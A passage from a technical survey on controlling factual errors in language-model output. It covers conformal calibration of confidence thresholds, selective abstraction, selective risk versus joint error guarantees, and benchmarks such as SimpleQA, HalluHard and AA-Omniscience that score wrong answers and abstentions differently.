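3. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of texts with an error.

With 25 example texts and α = 0.2, this is the 21st threshold. If the new prompts are exchangeable with the examples, conformal prediction implies that the released text has at least an 80% chance of containing no errors.

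Requiring 80% of texts to contain no error is much stricter than requiring 80% of claims to be right. If 15 claims remain in each text and errors are independent, 98.5% of the claims must be right to meet that stricter target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The model answered each prompt five more times, and a claim's confidence was the number of these answers that also contained it. These are approximate results:

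| Task | Texts with no error, before | Texts with no error, after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions from a search engine | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The method removed about half of the claims from most of the biographies, rather than all the claims from some and none from others. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it kept his newspaper career, books and teaching but removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations.

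The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples. With only 25 examples, the actual share of error-free texts varied between sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The method can also meet the guarantee by deleting nearly everything, since an empty text counts as error-free. The guarantee also depends on who judges the claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows an automatic entailment model to judge them, and the guarantee then applies to that model's judgments, including its mistaken ones.

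### Replacing a detail with a vaguer one

Deleting a claim about someone's date of birth discards useful information if the model has low confidence in the day but fairly high confidence in the year. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose selective abstraction, which replaces the doubtful detail with a vaguer statement. The model splits its own text into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a set threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions and rates those too. A program picks the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if there is none. Finally, the model rewrites the selected statements as continuous text.

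Counting claims can't show what this costs, because a vague claim is still a claim. Goren and colleagues therefore redefine coverage as the information in the new text divided by the information in the original. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

I(claim) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database that lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a scale from 0, for a claim true of everyone, to 1, for a claim true of only one person, "born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

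Suppose a model writes that the aviator Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1898. (She was born on that day in 1897.) Assume that 100 people in the database share any given birth date, 36,500 a birth year and 365,000 a decade of birth:

| Statement | Model's confidence | Information | Share of original information | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 24 July 1898 | 55% | 0.72 | 100% | no |
| Born in 1898 | 85% | 0.36 | 50% | no |
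| Born in the 1890s | 97% | 0.22 | 30% | yes |
| (nothing) | – | 0 | 0% | – |

At a 90% threshold, abstraction produces a true statement and keeps 30% of the information, while deletion keeps none. At an 80% threshold, abstraction releases a false year and deletion releases nothing. So abstraction can do worse than deletion when the model is confident in a less detailed claim that is still false. Measuring information on a logarithmic scale also gives vague statements a lot of credit. "Born in the 1890s" fits 3,650 times as many people as the exact date, yet keeps almost a third of its information.

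Goren and colleagues compared the two methods on the biography prompts from FActScore and on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects that call for long answers. They recalculated AURC with their new definition of coverage, over the range that both methods reached. The figures are in percent, and lower is better:

| Model | FActScore, deletion | FActScore, abstraction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction |
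|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Abstraction did better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 21% on FActScore and 13% on LongFact. The absolute error figures are probably too high, because the automatic checker counted a claim as wrong if it found no support in Wikipedia. A manual check found that it had marked almost a tenth of the true claims as wrong.

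Some of the advantage may arise because coverage weights claims by information, while risk counts them all equally. Suppose five of a text's ten claims are doubtful and one of the other five is wrong. Deleting the doubtful claims leaves one error in five, a risk of 20%. Replacing them with vague but true claims leaves one error in ten, a risk of 10%, even if the replacements add almost no information. For example, one biography of the film director George Cukor, produced with a threshold of 98%, states that he was "an older adult" at the end of his life. The model is instructed to leave out uninformative statements in the final rewrite, which should limit this effect but evidently doesn't remove it.

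Neither method removes errors to which the model assigns high confidence. In the Cukor biography, a threshold of 75% reduced his birth date to "the 1890s" but left a death date in 1993, which is ten years too late.

A simpler approach is to write the threshold into the prompt. Goren and colleagues told the two gpt-oss models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, or to revise a finished answer by the same rule. Across 36 biographies, the three thresholds gave similar results, and risk did not consistently fall as the threshold rose, so the prompts gave no useful trade-off. In a separate test, a program applied the threshold to claims gpt-oss-120b made about ten people. Raising the threshold from 20% to 80% lowered risk from 76% to 64% and coverage from 92% to 76%.

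Letting the model freely rewrite each doubtful claim, without a series of versions to choose from, came much closer to the full method's performance. Abstraction's AURC was only 7% to 8% better on average, and very slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting claims one at a time.

These experiments used the model's own stated percentages as confidence scores. Such percentages have often worked poorly for short answers, but here they ranked the claims of gpt-oss-120b with an AUROC of 74%, compared with 69% for the best score based on token probabilities. P(True) had an AUROC of 35%, worse than chance. Goren and colleagues did not test scores that need several samples, such as the one Mohri and Hashimoto used.

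### What coverage can mean

For a long text, coverage could mean the share of claims kept, the share of information kept, or how far the text meets the user's needs.

The share of claims kept is the easiest measure of coverage to calculate and to inflate. Suppose a patient asks for the dose of a medicine, and the answer gives the dose and nine background facts, such as who makes the medicine and when it went on sale. A system that deletes only the dose keeps 90% of the claims but fails to answer the question. A model that writes only a short list of trivial facts that are unlikely to be wrong can reach 100% coverage with no errors, because nothing has to be deleted.

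Measuring information penalises vagueness, but it has the same weakness, since it also compares the final text with the model's own first draft, and a first draft with little information can lose only a little. It also doesn't measure relevance, because an unusual shoe size narrows down the set of people as much as an unusual profession does. The estimates are rough too. On 100 claims, estimates based on Wikidata differed from a person's by 0.11 on average, which is as large as the difference in information between "born in London" and "born in England".

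How useful a text is depends on the reader. "Born in the 1890s" is enough for someone who wonders whether Earhart could remember the First World War, but not for someone compiling a family tree. Goren and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they had language models compare 100 original answers with their abstracted versions and judge which would be more useful to the person asking. The abstracted answer won 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, however, the original won 12 of 20 comparisons and the abstracted answer three. Often the two answers were about equally accurate and the original was more detailed. Yet GPT-5.2 also had the largest improvement in AURC on FActScore, so a better risk–coverage curve does not guarantee a more useful text.

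### Claims that depend on each other

Claims in a text are rarely independent. If a biography names the wrong football club, its claims about the player's goals for that club are likely to be wrong too. Min and colleagues found that the later parts of biographies contained more errors. They suggest this is because early mistakes lead to later ones, and because basic facts such as nationality, which tend to come first, are more common in the training data.

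Dependence can also make the edited text hard to understand. If a system deletes the name of the club and keeps "he scored 12 goals there", the reader can't tell which club "there" refers to. Goren and colleagues looked for this problem in ten biographies with 619 claims. They found 114 cases in which one claim supplied context for another, and abstraction left only four of the dependent claims unclear.

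Deleting claims is more dangerous in a chain of reasoning, because a reader can't follow a step without the one it builds on. Mohri and Hashimoto treated the steps of a maths solution as separate claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) instead requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

Dependence between claims in the same text also affects the guarantees. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrate on whole texts, so it doesn't matter whether errors within a text occur together. Goren and colleagues choose a threshold for a target share of wrong claims, and their theorem assumes that the claims are exchangeable. A thousand claims from 20 biographies are weaker evidence than a thousand claims from separate texts, because one person the model knows little about can account for dozens of errors. In Goren and colleagues' tests, the share of wrong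 claims was close to the target on average but varied between calibration sets.

### Error rates on long conversations

Published error rates for long answers range from about 1% to well over half, depending on the questions and on what counts as an error. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows error rates for GPT-5-thinking of 1.1% and 1.4% on two sets of LongFact questions and 3.7% on FActScore. With web search, all three rates are 1% or lower, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

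*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured 64.8% for the same model without search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many of which require obscure knowledge. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counts as an error if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong or if it doesn't support the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails. For programming, a whole response fails if it contains a single invented package or function.

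These are the average error rates over the four subjects for some of the leading models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | – |

Search mainly helped the models cite real sources. On questions about research papers, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of the claims, down from 73.8% without search. Many papers are available only as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

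In the three subjects that required citations, error rates tended to rise over the conversation. The models' input includes their earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first answer reappeared later. In programming, the error rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

The grader in this test uses the full text of the sources. SAFE, an earlier and widely used checker, uses only short extracts from search results, so it can miss evidence deeper in a document. On about 120 claims, the new grader agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Two people agreed 92.5% of the time.

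To stop models from gaining an advantage by writing less, Fan and colleagues check a random sample of up to five claims per response. This evens out the number of claims checked, but a model that wrote only safe trivia would still do well.

Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts, artworks and papers. The models abstained far more often on these than in long answers. They abstained more often when the artwork or paper was invented than when it was real but little known, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about the real ones to support a guess.

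## Guaranteed error rates for language models, 2023–2026

Mohri and Hashimoto set a threshold for claims using texts that people had already checked. The same approach works for whole answers, using a confidence score and a set of labelled questions to produce a threshold with a stated limit on the error rate.

### From a calibration set to a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple version of the procedure, based on the same binomial limit that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for image classifiers in 2017:

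1. Collect calibration questions of the kind that users will ask. The model answers each one, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong.
2. Fix K candidate thresholds before looking at the marks.
3. For each threshold, count the answers the system would release and the wrong ones among them. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true selective risk that has a probability of at most δ/K of being too low.
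4. Use the lowest confidence threshold whose limit meets the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

Suppose there are 300 calibration questions, the target is a selective risk of 10%, and δ is 5%. With five candidate thresholds, each limit is allowed a 1% chance of being too low.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper limit on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
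| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| 0.60 | 250 | 25 | 10.0% | 15.3% |

The procedure picks a threshold of 0.80, at which the system answers about half of the questions. Someone who looked only at the observed risk would have picked 0.60, where the true risk could easily be above 10%. The threshold of 0.95 fails despite its low observed risk because 60 answers are too few. Even when testing a single threshold and observing no errors, it takes 29 released answers to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10%. A limit of 5% takes 59 answers, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

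Dividing δ by K reduces the number of questions the system can answer. Without the division, each limit could be too low with a probability of 5%, the limit at 0.70 would fall to 9.5%, and the system could answer two thirds of the questions. But the probability that at least one of the five limits is too low could then exceed 5%. Dong and Shinnou's theorem includes the division, but their printed algorithm omits it and tries every calibration score as a threshold, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm.

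The 5% refers to the luck of the calibration set. If one repeated the whole procedure with many new sets, at most 5% of them would produce a threshold with a true risk above 10%. This says nothing about any particular answer, and an answer to a hard question may be much more likely than 10% to be wrong. The guarantee also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, so that one could shuffle them together without changing their joint distribution. (The binomial formula needs slightly more, namely that the questions are independent draws.)

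Researchers often call such methods "conformal", after conformal prediction, which traditionally returns a set of candidate answers. In that field, "coverage" means the chance that the set contains the right answer, so a predictor with 95% coverage may respond to every question. In selective prediction, 95% coverage means that the model abstains from 5% of questions, and the figure does not measure how often its answers are right.

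### Joint error rate or selective risk

Some guarantees limit the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers incorrectly. This can be much lower than the selective risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. For example, if a system answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong, its joint error rate is 5% but its selective risk is 25%.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, give a guarantee of this kind. With n calibration questions and a target α, they use the lowest threshold at which

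(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Under exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions, and the added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system gets it wrong. The proof requires that lowering the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers, so it doesn't work for selective risk, which can rise and fall as the threshold moves.

In the example with 300 questions, a joint target of 10% allows a threshold of 0.60, because 26/301 is 8.6%. The system then answers 83% of the questions, compared with 50% under a selective target of 10%. The joint guarantee is also weaker because it holds on average over calibration sets, not for 95% of them.

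Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The "agreement" score is the model's own estimate of how many of ten further samples match its answer. These are their results with the largest calibration sets, with the selective risk worked out from their averages:

| Questions and joint target | Score | Coverage | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
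|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | Agreement | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the text | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Agreement | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability of the text | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |

All four systems met their targets, but with the agreement score on TriviaQA, one in five released answers was wrong. Scoring answers by the probability of their text worked better on TriviaQA, where answers were short, and much worse on Temporal Sequences, where many were long.

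The added 1 matters mainly when there is little calibration data. With the agreement score and 20 calibration questions from TriviaQA, choosing the threshold by observed errors alone gave an average joint error rate of 12.5%, above the target, while the corrected rule gave 6.4%. With 800 questions, both methods gave about 7%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, limit the selective risk instead. To save on human labels, they also use questions graded by a program, which checks whether the model's answer implies the reference answer. They correct for the program's mistakes with the identity

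wrong answers = answers failed + wrong answers passed − right answers failed.

In the earlier example, where the grader failed 57 of 1,000 released answers, this gives 57 + 2 − 39 = 20. Lee and colleagues can't observe these numbers for the unlabelled questions, so they put a statistical limit on each.

With a target error rate of 25% and δ of 2%, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 73% of a set of search-engine questions, and 15.9% of those answers were wrong. The smaller Alpaca-7B answered 32%, with 6.9% wrong. Both error rates are far below 25% because the combined limits are cautious. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the method that used only human labels reached 75% coverage but needed a third more human labels.

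Neither kind of guarantee is simply stronger than the other. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about conformal methods in general, since they control different quantities and support different decisions.

### COIN and the answers it retains

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested limits on selective risk more widely, using five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, and five other models on questions about images. They scored confidence by semantic entropy for free-form answers and by entropy over the options for multiple choice. They set δ to 5% and used 100 random splits, each time calibrating on half the questions and testing on the other half. The average test error stayed below the target across a range of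 target levels, even when they calibrated on only a tenth of the data.

On CommonsenseQA, the system released 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers at a target error rate of 15%, and all of them at a target of 19%. Conformal alignment, an earlier method, released 49% at the 15% target. It trains an extra model to predict which answers are correct, then compares each new answer with the whole calibration set.

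The comparison probably favors COIN. Whenever the test error in a trial exceeded the target, Wang and colleagues recorded zero retained answers. Conformal alignment limits only the average error, so its error can exceed the target in many trials even when the method works as designed.

This way of counting also explains an odd result. COIN can use Hoeffding's inequality in place of the binomial limit, which gives the simpler formula

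upper limit = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is now the number of calibration answers released. For the 150 answers in the example, with a 1% chance of error, the limit is 16.4% instead of 9.4%. Hoeffding's limit is never the lower of the two, so it can't lead to more answers being released. Yet for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a target of 25%, COIN retained 92% of the correct answers with Hoeffding's limit and 79% with the binomial one. The binomial version must have scored zero in at least 13 or so of the 100 trials, although δ was 5%.

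Some of these failures may be chance variation in the test half. But COIN also tests many thresholds without dividing δ among them. Wang and colleagues argue that this is safe because the true risk typically rises as the threshold loosens, and because their formula accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. Taken literally, this formula would release no answers, because the strictest threshold admits a single calibration answer and the limit for one answer is at least 95%.

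A workable version starts at a threshold, chosen in advance, that should admit enough answers, then moves down a fixed list of lower thresholds until one fails the limit check. The procedure can end at a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one on the list. This happens with probability at most δ, so δ doesn't need to be divided among the thresholds. In the example with 300 questions, starting at 0.95 leads to a threshold of 0.70, and coverage rises from 50% to 67% with the same 95% guarantee.

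### Targets that no threshold can meet

A target can be out of reach because the model is wrong too often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the least that a system must abstain. Let μ be the error rate at full coverage and c the coverage. At most a share α of the answered questions can be wrong, and at worst all the unanswered ones would have been, so μ ≤ αc + (1 − c). Rearranging gives

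1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

On a task of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%. To reduce this to 10%, it must abstain at least 15.6% of the time. A model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 42% must abstain at least 35.6% of the time to reach the same target. These minimums are another form of the limit for a perfect ranking, and one can calculate them from the error rate alone, before choosing a confidence score.

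Real scores fall short of this limit, and a coarse score may leave no usable threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried counting how many of the ten samples matched the answer, a score that takes only whole values from 0 to 10. On TriviaQA with a joint target of 10%, this system abstained from every question once it had 300 calibration examples. Judging from their figures, about 81% of the answers matched all ten samples, and the wrong ones among them made up about 12% of all questions, so even the strictest threshold that released any answers would have exceeded the 10% target.

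A model that always abstains meets a joint target, but its selective risk is undefined because it answers nothing. In such cases, Dong and Shinnou's procedure reports failure, while Lee and colleagues' procedure returns the lowest risk limit it can support.

Another option is to return several candidate answers. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw 20 answers to each question and keep those above a confidence threshold, chosen so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. This can help when the model's first choice is wrong but a later sample is right.

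Sets of answers also have a limit on the lowest error rate they can guarantee. If none of the 20 samples is acceptable for 30 of 300 calibration questions, even keeping every sample misses those 30, so the calibration rule needs a target error rate of at least 31/301, or 10.3%. (Li and colleagues give the minimum as 30/301, which overlooks the extra 1 in their rule.) Li and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones. The guarantee typically failed for targets below the minimum and held for those above it. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but with diminishing returns.

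A set containing both "Canberra" and "Sydney" includes the right answer, but the user still has to know which one it is. Wang and colleagues object to sets for this reason. Li and colleagues reply that the user can always take the candidate the model is most confident in. That is true, but the guarantee applies to the whole set, not to any one candidate picked from it. Sets are therefore most useful to someone who can check a short list, such as a doctor considering possible diagnoses.

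### When conditions change after calibration

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, by Salem, Pontes and colleagues, tests what happens when the new questions or prompts differ from those used for calibration. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B met the target selective risk of 10% with its usual prompt. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, the model answered 67% of the questions under the old threshold, and 20.3% of those answers were wrong. With a more formally worded prompt, the risk stayed below the target at 7.8%.

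The usual remedy is to recalibrate. A new threshold for the reasoning prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%. Recalibration restores the guarantee only for the new conditions, and someone first has to notice that conditions have changed.

Calibrating a threshold for a new test also requires labelled questions from that test. With a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the ARC questions. With a threshold calibrated on labelled ARC questions instead, it answered none after 25 examples, 28% after 50, 56% after 100 and 70% after 500. Twenty-five examples were too few because guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 29 answers without an error.

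Salem and colleagues' systems answered no TriviaQA questions, whether they were calibrated on NQ-Open or on 500 questions from TriviaQA itself. Salem and colleagues concluded that thresholds don't transfer between such datasets, but it's more likely that these models and scores couldn't meet a 10% error target on TriviaQA at all.

### Guarantees about the grader's verdicts

A guarantee for whole answers, like one for single claims, applies to the grader's verdicts, even when they are wrong. For TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues by default counted an answer as correct if a small model scored its similarity to the reference above 0.7. Lee and colleagues require the answer to imply the reference, but they list "released in 2008" as correct for a film whose reference date is 25 December 2008, even though the year doesn't imply the day.

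Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and added an allowance for wrong answers that the grader might mark as correct. The allowance was one percentage point for TriviaQA and five for Temporal Sequences, so a measured joint limit of 5% on Temporal Sequences supports a limit of only 10% on true errors.

### Separate limits for separate groups

A model can meet an overall risk limit of 10% with a risk of 5% on easy questions and 25% on hard ones, if enough of the questions are easy. Its overall risk can then exceed the limit if hard questions become more common. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested on a mixture in which half were hard. The overall risk exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B's average risk was 9.9%, so it probably exceeded the limit only slightly in most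 of those trials.

With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the selective risk never exceeded 10% for either model. If the risk is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mixture of the groups. Separate thresholds therefore protect against changes in the mixture but not against changes within a group, such as a new prompt.

"Hard" here meant that the model itself had low confidence, which might have made a confidence threshold fail almost by definition. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using another model's confidence to define difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2%.

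Their full method, published in July 2026, arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A question first faces the threshold for its own small group. If it fails, or if the group has too little data for a threshold, it faces the threshold of the larger group above. The method calibrates that second threshold only on questions that the smaller groups left unanswered, because these tend to be harder. It also divides δ among all the groups, so that every limit holds at once with the stated probability. These are the results on ARC without any change in the mixture:

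| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, hierarchy | Risk, one threshold | Risk, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The hierarchy reduces coverage by 37 and 22 percentage points for the first two models. For Qwen3-4B, about 11 of the 37 points come from dividing δ among five groups, and the rest from the way the method calibrates each group. Qwen3-4B's risk of 1.8% is far below the 10% target, so much of the lost coverage went toward reducing risk further than the target required.

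The single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although δ was 5% and the test questions came from the same source. A more likely cause than the one Salem and colleagues give is that the method chose among 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them. They attribute the result to the small calibration set, which made the binomial limit loose, but a loose limit should make a system abstain more often. The measured risk also varies by chance, because each test covered only a few hundred answers. The hierarchy exceeded the target in none of the 500 trials with Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and in 3% with Gemma-3-4B.

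The more groups there are, the more calibration answers each one needs for the guarantee. With δ divided among five groups, even a group with no errors needs 44 released calibration answers to support a 10% error limit, compared with 29 for a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, which has many subjects and much harder questions, the method released almost no answers at that limit.

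## Benchmarks that score wrong answers and abstentions differently, 2024–2026

Most benchmarks for language models report accuracy over all questions, giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model loses nothing by guessing, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than "I don't know". A system that abstains to stay within a risk limit therefore usually scores lower on leaderboards than it would by guessing.

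### The case against plain accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made the best-known criticism of this scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They first explain why a model trained only to imitate text makes false statements, even if that text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

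Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining never has the highest expected score, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers suspect that saying "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

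*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

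p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score of answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering scores higher than abstaining on average exactly when p is greater than t, which is Chow's rule with t = 1 − d.

A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as the later version has it.) The penalty can completely change which policy looks best. These are the total scores for three thresholds in the ten-question example:

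| Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.72 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.30 (answers everything) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −30 |

Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues also want evaluators to state the penalty in the prompt and to add it to the benchmarks people already follow instead of creating separate tests for hallucination.

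No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that stating the penalty makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary. One model can then score best at every penalty by abstaining more when the penalty is higher. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that rarely does depends on the penalty chosen.

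Models will still need to abstain sometimes, even with further improvements and web search. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. When a search turns up nothing useful, scoring by accuracy alone still rewards guessing over abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues concede that grading answers on three levels is crude. Such grading penalizes a slightly wrong number as much as a dangerous falsehood, and hedges and requests for clarification don't fit well into any grade. They argue only that three grades are better than two.

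The proof shows that guessing maximises accuracy, but not that models guess because developers pursued accuracy. The 2026 version adds an experiment on the incentive. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than a single answer at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, however, the method was changed so that the models chose the better of their two answers and never abstained.

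### SimpleQA and its F-score

SimpleQA's three grades separate abstentions from errors. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and selective accuracy. If a model answers A of N questions and gets c right, the F-score is 2c/(N + A). An additional answer with probability p of being right adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score.

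A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right. For a model at 80%, the break-even point is 40%. So the F-score discourages only guesses that are more likely wrong than right, and the break-even point is lowest for the weakest models.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chose a simple penalty for wrong answers instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. It also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard.

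The models have no web access. They are told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but not how much better. A second model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

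The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and the break-even confidence is 50% for every model and topic. A model that withheld all answers below 90% confidence, as a doctor might want, would usually score lower than if it also gave those between 50% and 90%.

When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the break-even confidence to one third.

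Artificial Analysis doesn't headline coverage or selective risk, but one can calculate both from the index and the accuracy, leaving out partially correct answers:

- joint error rate = accuracy − index
- coverage = 2 × accuracy − index
- selective risk = joint error rate / coverage

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page gave Claude Fable 5 an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. The model therefore answered 22% of the questions wrongly (65 − 43), so its coverage was 87% (65 + 22) and its selective risk was about 25% (22/87).

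Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5 this is 22/35, or 63%, which does not mean that 63% of its answers were wrong. For each model below, two of the first three figures are published and the others follow by arithmetic:

| Model | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate | Joint error rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
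|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1, November 2025** | | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 5 | 49% | 31% | 67% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | −10 | 81% | 49% | 88% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | −6 | 26% | 22% | 38% | 58% |
| **Version 1, August 2026** | | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 63% | 22% | 87% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 37 | 62% | 24% | 85% | 28% |
| **Version 1.1, November 2026** | | | | | | |
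| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 54 | 11% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
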